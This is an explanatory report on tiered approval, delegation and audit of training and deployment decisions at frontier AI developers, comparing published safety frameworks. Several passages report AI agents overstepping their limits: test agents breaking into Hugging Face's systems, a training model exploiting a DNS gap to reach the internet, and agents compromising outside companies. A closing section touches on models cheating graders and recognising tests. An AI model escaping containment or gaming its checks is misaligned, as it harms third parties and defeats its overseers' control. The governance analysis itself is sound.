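# Tiered approval and random audit of training and deployment decisions at frontier AI developers

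## Which decisions need approval, and what are tiers, delegation and audits?

Tiered approval divides an organisation's decisions by size or risk. A team makes small decisions itself, an executive has to approve larger ones, and the board of directors makes the largest. In a random audit, someone who took no part in the decisions later picks some of them by chance and compares each with the rules and the evidence of the time. Nobody knows beforehand whose decision will be picked. Companies have long used both methods to control spending. Frontier AI developers, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have to decide who may start training a new model, loosen its safeguards or put it on sale.

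There is little direct evidence on how frontier AI developers divide such decisions, and most of it comes from the developers themselves. Purchasing, financial auditing, software engineering and drug regulation have much longer records, and researchers have measured things in those fields that they cannot yet measure inside an AI company.

### From planning to release

A frontier model is a network of artificial neurons, and the strengths of the connections between them, its weights, determine what it does. During training, the model processes enormous numbers of examples, and an algorithm changes the weights slightly when the model makes mistakes. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training uses compute, the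 computing power of specialised chips, which developers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP), hours of chip time or money. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, the data, labour and compute needed to develop a leading system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

A developer planning its next model faces at least eight kinds of decision: reserving compute, starting the training run, continuing it, changing data or safeguards along the way, deploying the model internally, giving it tools or wider access, releasing it, and updating it afterwards.

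The first decision is how much compute to allocate. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning phase in which the developer allocates resources, works out how much compute the model needs and runs preliminary experiments. Reserving chips harms nobody, and the developer can still use them for something else. Campos and colleagues still recommend that developers do most of their risk work in this phase, partly because strong containment takes a long time to build and partly because nobody is yet under pressure from a release deadline.

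A training run may go on for weeks or months, and somebody has to decide repeatedly whether to let it continue. An AI model can pose risks while it is still in training, as Campos and colleagues point out, whereas an aircraft's safety risks begin when it flies. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Agents under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that OpenAI's next model might reach the most dangerous level of cyber capability in the company's own rules. OpenAI also stopped its frontier models from doing any work on its research machines that could execute code or reach the internet through tools, and later let such jobs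 resume after assessing them individually.

Changes to data and safeguards add to the count. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, call release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. They want developers to record the earlier choices that made the release inevitable, such as which training environments the developer filtered, which evaluations it ran and which incidents it classed as minor. None of these looks like a decision to launch an AI model, and a junior engineer could make any of them during routine work.

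*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Staff may use a version with fewer safeguards than the one customers will get, and they may apply it to the company's most valuable work, including research on the next model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that outsiders know far less about how developers decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on public releases. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds that external oversight of internal deployment remains limited even as developers increasingly use their best models to automate their own research.

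Once staff at OpenAI have the model, they can let it use more of the internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Each such connection should count as a separate decision, because tools, prompts and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it plan and act) can change what the model can do without further training. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend tiers of access to internal models, based on what each person needs. Those tiers determine who may use a model, not who may approve its use.

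Releasing a model affects people outside the company. A developer can later withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though it cannot undo what customers have already done with it. It cannot recall published weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that users can remove the safeguards of such a model more easily. Models also change after release, and The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted in April 2025 that developers increasingly update models without fully retraining them. A company that reviewed only its launches would miss these changes.

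OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. That gives two clear review points for eight kinds of decision. Starting a run, continuing it and altering its data all happen during research, so a review at the end of that stage does not by itself settle who decides on them.

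### Delegation by amount, and where money misleads

Ordinary companies have a simple way of sorting decisions. The board holds the authority to spend the company's money and passes part of it down within stated limits; that part is delegated authority. An invented firm might set its limits like this:

| Who may approve | Single purchase | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Team manager | up to $50,000 | software licences, a few computers |
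| Executive | over $50,000, up to $5 million | a year's contract with a data supplier |
| Board | above $5 million | a long lease on a data centre |

The table works because everyone can read the amount off the invoice and because, in purchasing, that amount is roughly what the company could lose.

The second condition fails for AI models. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a gap in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and gained limited internet access from an environment that should have had none. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. Changing a network setting costs almost nothing, so a spending limit would not have sent this decision to anyone beyond the engineer who configured it. Tampering with data can cost just as little. An update to the *International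 AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of attacks on a model's training data that take as few as 250 malicious documents.

Costly decisions can be harmless, or even protective. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI extended its monitoring of what its models do with tools, which Help Net Security reports adds an estimated 20 per cent to the compute cost of the monitored activity. In a large company, that could easily be enough money to require board approval. Under the invented table, the board would then have to deliberate over a safeguard, while one engineer could approve a hole in the network. Serving an already released model to twice as many customers may also cost a great deal without adding any new ability.

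The cost of the initial training run still gives a board some indication of what the finished system can do, but it has become a weaker guide. For years, developers improved models mainly by making them bigger and using more data and compute in initial training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training and from extra compute at the time of use.

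Developers' own safety rules classify models by capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, sorts models into risk tiers by what they could help someone do or could do alone, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help. Risk tiers are levels of danger, while approval tiers are levels of authority, so a company needs a further rule stating which level of management handles each level of danger.

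### Approval, notification, veto and audit

A company can involve someone at a higher level in a decision in several ways, which differ most in what happens if that person does nothing.

| Control | Who acts | When | If that person stays silent | What can still be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The approver consents | Before the action | The action does not happen | Everything, since nothing has begun |
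| Notification | The decision-maker informs someone | Before, during or after | The action goes ahead | Depends on how much warning the notice gives |
| Veto | A second party objects | From the moment it learns of the plan | The action goes ahead | All of it before the start; later, only what has not yet happened |
| After-the-fact audit | An independent checker examines the decision | After the action | The decision stands unexamined | Reversible effects, and the rules for next time |

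American drug regulation uses several of these side by side. The US drug regulator, the FDA (2004), sorts changes in the manufacture of an approved drug into four classes by their potential to affect the drug's safety or effectiveness, not by their price. Some changes need the agency's approval before the firm distributes anything made in the new way. For others, the firm gives notice either at least 30 days before distribution or at the time of distribution. It describes the smallest changes in an annual report. The current federal rule, eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, requires the firm to notify the agency of every change beyond the variations that its approval already covers.

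Under the same rule, if the agency disapproves a change that the firm has already put into effect, it may order the firm to stop distributing the product, according to eCFR. That order comes too late for patients who have already taken the changed drug. The comparison with AI holds only in part. An outside regulator runs the drug scheme with the force of law, and the products have a known recipe. AI developers set their own approval tiers, and nobody can yet list in advance which changes to a model will prove minor.

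*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes phasing in controls on training runs. Developers would begin by notifying the government of planned frontier runs. Later, the regulator might require a risk assessment beforehand, such as a safety case, which is a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually, certain runs might need regulatory approval, as rocket launches do. Developers could share much the same information at every step, but the regulator would have increasing power to hold up the run.

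A right to be informed is different from a veto, though people easily confuse the two. An outside evaluator working on site can look, warn and perhaps publish, but Rosenbacke and colleagues found no leading AI laboratory that had described who outside the company can stop anything. They also argue that control over an irreversible decision is real only if someone can prevent or limit the action before its consequences become fixed. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can cut off further model output from a research job within 35 seconds of a stop order, but even a stop that fast does not undo messages an agent has already sent.

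An audit comes later still, but it can find what the people on the spot missed. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from their agents in May 2026, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, only an audit in July made its wider significance clear. By then the agents had compromised parts of two companies' systems. That audit covered the agents' behaviour, whereas an audit of decisions would check who had judged the May traffic unimportant, on what evidence, and whether the rules allowed that person to decide alone. Both theory and experience help determine which control suits which kind of decision, and the choice depends heavily on how much of the damage can still be repaired.

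### Risk owner, board oversight and independent audit

All these controls need people to operate them. The framework that Campos and colleagues published in February 2025 proposes roles for AI developers, borrowed from industries such as banking and aviation. It does not describe what any developer currently does. It defines the risk owner as the person personally responsible for managing a particular risk. Oversight means that the board supervises how senior management makes decisions about risk. Audit is an independent function that is outside the peer pressure of the teams managing the risk and has the standing to challenge their decisions.

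The scheme might apply to the imaginary developer's network settings as follows. The head of research infrastructure owns the risk that a model in training reaches the internet, and she approves or refuses changes to the settings. The board asks senior management how many changes were made, how many exceptions there were and whether the limits held, but it does not look at individual settings. An auditor draws twenty of last year's changes and checks whether each had the approval it needed and whether the evidence supported that approval. An auditor who had approved the changes beforehand would be checking his own decisions, which is a good reason to keep auditors out of the approval chain.

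The framework also separates advice from decisions. A chief risk officer runs the process and challenges the executives but does not own any of the risks, because an executive with a deadline is poorly placed to judge whether meeting it matters more than the danger. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a named person should own each decision so that others can question that person afterwards, since individuals tend not to be held accountable when a whole committee is responsible.

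Boards have a particular weakness because they depend on what management tells them. Campos and colleagues warn that managers at each level have an incentive to pass on good news, so senior leaders may receive only a small fraction of the information about a risk. They would therefore give internal auditors a mandate to investigate any process in the company and have them report directly to the board's audit committee, rather than to the executives whose decisions they examine.

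## Who signs off under the developers' own rules?

The two companies with the most detailed published rules usually approve models without asking their boards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other employee decide whether the company can accept the risks of its models, then inform the board. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides after getting advice from an internal committee, and the board can overturn the decision.

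Both arrangements appear in the companies' safety frameworks, the published rules under which a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Neither company appears to have published a table like the invented purchasing one that assigns an approver to each amount of compute. Their rules base approval on an assessment of risk, and they cover executives in much more detail than the engineers who make most of the decisions.

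### Anthropic: two approvers and a Risk Report

The central document in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the Risk Report. It describes how the company's models could contribute to a catastrophe, what tests have revealed about them and which safeguards are in place, and it explains whether the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, a report goes through four steps:

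1. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outside experts too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report together with the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the development and deployment plans that depend on it can go ahead.
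4. The two of them promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and who elect directors.

The directors and trustees are only notified at the last step, but they receive the internal criticism, so an objection that the two executives overruled can still reach people above them. Anthropic also shares the full report with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Until July 2026, Anthropic committed in its policy to sharing the full report with all of those staff. It attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

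The RSO has an unusual combination of jobs: approving relevant development and deployment decisions, overseeing how the company carries out the policy, receiving reports of possible violations and settling questions of interpretation. Campos and colleagues would separate the job of challenging executives from the job of making decisions. Anthropic's arrangement has the advantage that the RSO can hold up a plan by withholding approval, while an adviser can only argue against it. However, the RSO is a member of staff, and the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the RSO and the chief executive. Anthropic does address one conflict of interest by requiring that at least one board member receive any employee report about the RSO's own conduct.

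The four steps apply to Risk Reports, not to individual launches. One report can cover many models, and Anthropic may release a new model weeks before the next report is due. If that model is significantly more capable than any the company has already analysed publicly, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of its risks when it deploys the model. The policy does not explicitly require the same sequence of drafting, criticism and approval for these analyses. The RSO's general duty to approve "relevant" decisions presumably covers them, but Anthropic does not define "relevant".

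Earlier versions gave the approvers less discretion. According to the changelog, version 2 (October 2024) kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, introduced one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and expanded the RSO's duties. It also replaced a system of tests fixed in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to keep approving them beforehand. The approvers' main job under version 2 was therefore to judge whether a model had come close to a dangerous level of ability and, if so, whether the matching safeguards were good enough.

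In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer weigh risks against benefits. This requires much more judgment than checking whether a required safeguard exists, so a launch date can influence their decision even when both act in good faith.

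### When Anthropic's board and trustees must agree

If "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the chief executive and the RSO cannot approve a Risk Report by themselves. Anthropic also requires explicit approval from both the board and the LTBT.

Marginal risk is the risk that one company's models add to the risk other developers' models already cause. As an invented example, suppose criminals have a 2.0 per cent chance of carrying out a terrible attack this year with the help of other companies' models, and the chance rises to 2.1 per cent if Anthropic releases its own. The total risk of 2.1 per cent may be far too high, but the marginal risk is only 0.1 percentage points, which looks tolerable.

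Anthropic has a serious reason for allowing this argument. If the most careful developer stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on leading models. But every developer can make the same argument at the same time. Five companies could each point to the other four, each add a little risk, and together produce a risk that none would have accepted alone. The argument also becomes easier to make as competitors become more reckless, which is when a company's executives are likely to feel the most commercial pressure. That seems a good reason to send it to people with less to gain from a launch, although only the trustees are required to have no financial stake.

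When Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with other developers, the report also has to cover how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how much the comparison influenced the assessment, and what benefits come from continuing. It also has to describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

A marginal argument that plays some part in the decision triggers the longer explanation, but only one that plays a "major role" triggers the vote. Anthropic doesn't specify what counts as "major", and the RSO's job includes interpreting the policy. So the RSO may determine whether the final decision goes to the board or stays with the RSO and the chief executive. Directors and trustees receive the report either way and could object to the classification, but by then the executives have approved it.

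The LTBT has gained other powers. Anthropic (2026) noted in April, with version 3.2, that the trustees can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, that they approve the choice of reviewers, and that the company must brief them regularly. Anthropic may send the report to an outside reviewer up to a week after the board and trustees receive it, and the reviewer then has 30 days to comment. The trustees may therefore have to vote before they have read the review, though Anthropic wants to work towards finishing reviews before the vote.

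The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the LTBT. The board can therefore refuse to loosen the policy, though it normally leaves individual decisions under it to two executives.

### OpenAI: an advisory group that cannot block

OpenAI separates advice from decision more sharply. Its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is an internal committee that draws on several parts of the company, according to OpenAI (2025). Under Appendix B of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, SAG reviews the evidence for each deployment that the framework covers, estimates how much risk remains after the safeguards, and sends "OpenAI Leadership" a recommendation with its reasons. The recommendation can range from approval to further tests or stronger protections.

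OpenAI Leadership means the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person makes every final decision, including whether to deploy and whether to accept the remaining risk. Appendix B states that leadership can decide without SAG's participation, because SAG has no ability to "filibuster". The chief executive can overrule a SAG recommendation for another month of testing, or decide before SAG has finished its review.

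There is a reasonable case for this design. One identifiable person accepts the risk, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend, and disagreement within a small group of experts cannot stop a decision. Waiting for a committee could also be dangerous in an emergency. The framework has a fast track in which SAG handles a report urgently while its chair works with leadership on an immediate response.

The weakness is that OpenAI Leadership chooses SAG's members and chair, and so controls who advises on its own decisions. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership may renew. The chair, who has the last word within the group, is expected to rotate. Leadership could decline to renew the term of a member who objected to three launches in a row without breaking any rule. SAG can bring in independent experts, whose opinions become part of the evidence, but the framework does not require it to.

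### What OpenAI's board can overturn

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the board, sits above the chief executive. OpenAI lets it see the company's processes, review decisions and demand reports. Appendix B reserves the power to reverse a decision for the board rather than the SSC, and the board may also order a different course of action.

Directors can use that power only if they hear about the decision in time. Anthropic's executives have to send them each approved report promptly. OpenAI's Appendix B does not comparably require that the SSC be told about every decision before it takes effect. OpenAI has promised the full board periodic safety briefings, but a briefing every few months could easily come after a launch.

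State officials have since strengthened the committee's position. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed on certain conditions not to oppose the plan. The SSC remains a committee of the Foundation and can require safeguards, including halting a model's release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board, not the company's, but may attend the company's board meetings as an observer. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

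Under these conditions, the SSC no longer needs the full board to stop a release. OpenAI also cannot edit the conditions as freely as its own framework, because it made these commitments to law enforcement officials. But the conditions apply most clearly to releases. To stop a training run or an internal system, the committee would have to rely on its more general power to require safeguards.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that California, one of the two states, had since sued OpenAI, and that its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". These are allegations, and the report does not describe the suit as a claim that OpenAI broke the 2025 conditions.

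OpenAI has a second set of rules, written for regulators. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, while the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation for the company's own approach. For Europe, the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversee the risks. OpenAI presents important changes to the governance framework to those directors and to the SSC "for oversight". SAG recommends changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and leadership decides, as with a launch. Unlike Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's apparently does not need the board's approval to rewrite the company's safety rules, although the board could reverse the change.

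### A three-stage review and an unfinished rewrite

In November 2026, OpenAI set out separate precautions for three stages of work on a model, with a safety review between stages. During research, staff keep the model in a sandbox, a computing environment with limited outside connections. During internal deployment, they test whether it behaves as intended and watch it closely. Before and during external deployment, the main concern is misuse and misbehaviour at scale.

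OpenAI's public description leaves SAG's role in the compulsory reviews between these stages unclear. It says the determinations "may" be reviewed with SAG, under the SSC's oversight, but Appendix B makes SAG responsible for reviewing each deployment within the framework's scope. The two can be reconciled, since many models that pass from research to internal use may fall outside that scope, and "may" could simply mean that SAG reviews the harder cases. It could also mean that a team can move a powerful model to the next stage without SAG if the team judges the case to be routine. The difference matters a great deal because OpenAI's worst incidents have involved unreleased models.

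The rules may also change soon. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said that much of the document dates from 2023 and that its models were approaching or crossing the document's thresholds. OpenAI presented the tighter safety measures as part of a wider shift, not solely as a response to the breach.

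No new version appears to be public. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to place Astra, its next model, at the Critical level for cyber capability. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run, and mentioned that a further framework was in preparation. Until OpenAI publishes a replacement, Appendix B is the best public description of who decides, although the company considers the arrangement it describes out of date in other respects.

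It is also unclear who now prepares the evidence for SAG, whose reviews can only be as good as the tests and reports it receives. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) cites a Financial Times claim that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. An approval chart would not show whether it does, which is one reason to read such charts with care.

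### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Naver

The other developers publish less about their approval routes. Their frameworks from 2024 and 2025 mostly name a type of decision-maker and leave out what happens when people disagree. Companies revise these documents often, so the details may have changed.

Under Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, the company deploys a model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" finds its safety case adequate. An earlier edition gave examples of such bodies, including an AGI Safety Council inside Google DeepMind. This is prior approval by a committee, rather than by two executives as at Anthropic or one as at OpenAI. The phrase does not specify which committee will decide on a particular model, or whether its members report to the executive who wants to launch it.

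Under Meta's framework of February 2025, research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed, examine the remaining risk. A leadership group then approves the release, asks for more testing or demands further safeguards. Microsoft's framework of the same month gives the final decision to executive officers responsible for AI governance, or to their delegates. They receive the test results and a recommendation that must argue, among other things, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Without a published limit on delegation, an outsider cannot know how junior the person making the decision may be.

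xAI's framework of August 2025 assigns risk owners to areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control. That makes somebody responsible for each danger, but it does not clearly establish who approves a launch when the risk owner objects.

Naver, a South Korean internet company, sends decisions higher than any other developer here. Under its 2024 framework, a research centre discusses risks with the teams concerned, a working group on risk management chooses which issues to raise, and the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. The working group therefore controls which issues the board decides.

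| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who is told | Who can reverse | Internal deployment covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts, with criticism from staff | Chief executive and RSO; also the board and LTBT if marginal risk plays a major role | Board, LTBT, at least 200 staff | The policy names nobody | Yes, for the riskiest internal models |
| OpenAI | SAG | Chief executive or a designated person | SSC, through access to processes and reports | Board; the SSC can halt a release | In some cases |
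| Google DeepMind | Teams that prepare the safety case | A corporate governance body | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, for large-scale use of models with advanced AI research abilities |
| Meta | Research and product teams, other reviewers | A leadership group | Unclear | Unclear | Partly, through limits on access |
| Microsoft | Staff who document the tests and safeguards | Executive officers or their delegates | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
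| xAI | Risk owners, by area | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Naver | A research centre and a working group | Board or its risk management committee | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

A company marked "unclear" in the table may still have a rule, since companies keep many of their procedures private. A board can also normally overrule or dismiss executives, whatever the safety framework contains.

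### Models that only staff use

Internal deployment was for a long time the largest gap in these rules. A company's staff usually use its most capable system before customers do, but frameworks built around a release date barely covered that period. In 2025, Stix and colleagues at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research warned that governance of internal deployment was largely absent.

Several companies have since partly closed this gap. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Meta's framework restricts access to a model that reaches its high risk level to a core research team, but this restriction doesn't establish who approves each use.

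Anthropic includes an internal model in its Risk Reports if the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier models in either of two areas. One is high-stakes misalignment, where an AI system might sabotage important assets it has access to. The other is automated research that speeds up dangerous technologies, including AI itself. At a minimum, the reports must include any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

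Anthropic's deadline for publishing a risk analysis depends on when the company itself determines that a new model's risks significantly exceed those of everything it has analysed publicly. Suppose its researchers start using a model on 1 March and the company makes that determination on 20 March. It then has 30 days, until 19 April, to publish the analysis, by which time the model could have been doing research for seven weeks. Publication is separate from approval, and the RSO may well have approved the use on the first day, but outsiders would have no way of knowing.

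If Anthropic deploys such a model internally between two Risk Reports, it must discuss in the next report how it made the decision and whether the decision still appears reasonable in light of new information. This resembles an after-the-fact audit, which is rare in the published rules, except that Anthropic reviews its own decision.

OpenAI's coverage is less clear. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that the company has released and "in some cases internally", where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight. If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use. The company must record why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Recording those conditions is useful because a later checker can compare them with events. The passage on internal use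 does not name an approver, however. For the details of deployment governance, the framework refers readers to Appendix B, which assigns the decisions to the chief executive.

The three-stage review of November 2026 goes further by making the move into internal use a separate checkpoint. But it does not specify who approves the many later steps in which staff give an internal model more tools and access.

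### Approval of routine changes

The published rules for approvals below executive level come mainly from computer security. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two danger levels. For models at the lower level, High capability, OpenAI requires a formal process in which staff authorise, document, test and approve changes to systems before putting them into use. Changes to critical infrastructure should have more than one approver, and the company should be able to undo changes. Under OpenAI's governance framework, access to unreleased model weights can also require approval from several people.

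In October 2024, Anthropic published similar plans, which it described as non-binding. Its security team would review changes to infrastructure. Employees who needed access to model weights would have to justify the request and get a colleague's approval, and their access would be temporary. An Executive Risk Council would oversee the security programmes.

Rules like these require a second person to review changes that are easy to make but dangerous. The kind of network setting that let an OpenAI model reach the internet in September 2026 should count as critical infrastructure, which would mean one engineer could not change it alone. It is not publicly known whether anyone applied the rule in that case. A second approver might also have missed the gap, since a flawed configuration can look normal.

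The same rules provide little control over decisions about what a model learns. A researcher might add a training environment that rewards the model for breaking into computers, or remove a filter from the training data. Change management for systems and applications might cover the code edit, and the reviewer would probably check whether the code works. Neither company's framework names anyone who must approve the edit based on how it could affect the model's behaviour.

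### How 12 frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which graded 12 companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover the identification, analysis, treatment and governance of risk. Each framework received a percentage on each criterion, and overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent.

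The results for boards were particularly poor. The reviewers found a board risk committee at only three of the 12 companies, and the other nine scored 10 per cent or less on that criterion. Such a committee gives a few directors the time and the duty to study risks that the full board would discuss only briefly. Without one, a rule that sends the hardest decisions to the board may send them to people who are unlikely to understand them.

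The standard is open to argument. Campos and Papadatos, who proposed the scheme of risk owners, oversight and audit for AI developers, are among the graders, so companies lost marks partly for departing from a model that some graders favour. A small developer could also reasonably let its whole board handle risk. Still, banks and airlines adopted similar structures after serious failures, and a difference in preference doesn't explain a score of 10 per cent or less.

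The larger limit is that the scores grade published documents, not conduct. A company that kept a strict approval process private would score badly. OpenAI can earn credit for its Safety Advisory Group even if the chief executive ignores every recommendation, and Anthropic can earn credit for an exception that its executives never use.

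## Who decides on training runs and computing power?

Before a training run can start, a developer has to buy computing power, divide it among its projects and judge whether the run is safe enough. The first is a financial decision and the second is a matter of priorities. Developers' safety rules deal almost entirely with the third.

OpenAI wants several senior leaders to review a safety case for each frontier reinforcement learning run, and any of them can refuse approval. Its researchers and automated monitors can also stop a run in progress. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development decisions.

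Money also affects the safety decision. Suppose a run uses 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each. The run costs $2.4 million a day, and a two-week stop wastes $33.6 million if the chips stand idle. Whoever stops it may have to explain that loss to colleagues who bought the chips or gave up their own projects for the run.

### Buying compute and dividing it

Developers sign enormous compute contracts long before they know which models they will train. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. Most companies would need their board's consent for a purchase even close to that size. Directors can ask whether the company can afford the contract, but they cannot assess the dangers of a model that nobody has designed yet.

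Anthropic may review such purchases for safety. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the RSO reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. Anthropic's example is partnerships for deploying models, so it is unclear whether the RSO also reviews contracts for chips.

Once a company has computing power, its executives usually decide how to divide it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described OpenAI's process in an October 2025 podcast interview with Matthew Berman. Senior leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman and applications head Fidji Simo, split the compute between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divided the research share among projects, and a small team reassigned chips as projects wound down. Brockman called the process "pain and suffering", which suggests that teams got their chips by arguing for them rather than through a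 formula.

Google once used something closer to a market. David Luan, who had worked at both companies, told the Latent Space podcast in 2024 that researchers at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories, received credits to spend on chips. Anyone who wanted a giant run had to persuade around 20 colleagues to give up their own work. Luan thought this made it hard for Google to concentrate enough compute on one large model. The credits gave many researchers some control over big runs, but a researcher who refused to give up her credits probably wanted the chips for her own work and had no particular view on whether the run was safe. Google merged Brain into Google DeepMind in 2023 and may now divide compute differently.

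Anthropic's policy does not describe how the company ranks projects that compete for chips, but it makes the RSO responsible for overseeing whether the policy gets enough resources, which could include compute for safety tests.

### The 20 per cent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI made its best-known promise about dividing compute. It pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then to a new safety team, Superalignment, to be used over the next four years. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, would look for ways to ensure that AI systems behave as intended even when they are much smarter than people.

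Both leaders left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI moved the team's remaining members into other groups. Later that month, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Kahn's sources were anonymous and Leike gave no figures, so outsiders cannot work out the exact shortfall. But several sources gave Kahn the same account, and it fits what Leike wrote.

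The pledge was also vague. According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or very little until the fourth year. A manager could therefore turn down almost any request and still say the company would deliver the compute later.

The promise also covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so OpenAI could have kept the promise while giving safety research a rapidly shrinking share of its total compute. Suppose OpenAI had secured 1,000 units by then. The team would get 200 units over four years, or 50 a year if they were spread evenly. If OpenAI used 2,000 units in 2026, the team's 50 would be 2.5 per cent of that year's total.

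OpenAI did not publicly name anyone who could enforce the pledge. A yearly minimum would have helped, especially if the board had received figures on the team's compute use and been required to hold back other large projects until the team got its share. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, makes the RSO responsible for its rule on "sufficient resources" but sets no amount.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* also gives a figure of 20 per cent for the extra compute OpenAI spends on monitoring models that use tools. This compute is easier to protect than the Superalignment team's, which the team had to ask for, because OpenAI requires monitoring for certain jobs and must do more of it when researchers run more of those jobs.

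### What goes into a safety case for training

OpenAI's guidelines, published on 28 September 2026, set out what the safety documentation for a frontier reinforcement learning run should contain. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, with an argument connecting each claim to evidence.

For example, a team might claim that its model will not reach the internet during training. It could argue that the model would have to break through two independent barriers to do so, and support this with the results of serious attempts to break each one. Test results without an explanation of why they show the run is safe would not be a safety case.

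OpenAI wants the documentation to cover containment, monitoring and alignment training, which is the attempt to make the model act as its developers intend. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, AI agents and human reviewers would look for flaws in the training data, and graders would penalise models for cheating on their tasks. Developers would also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds at which this awareness would block the run.

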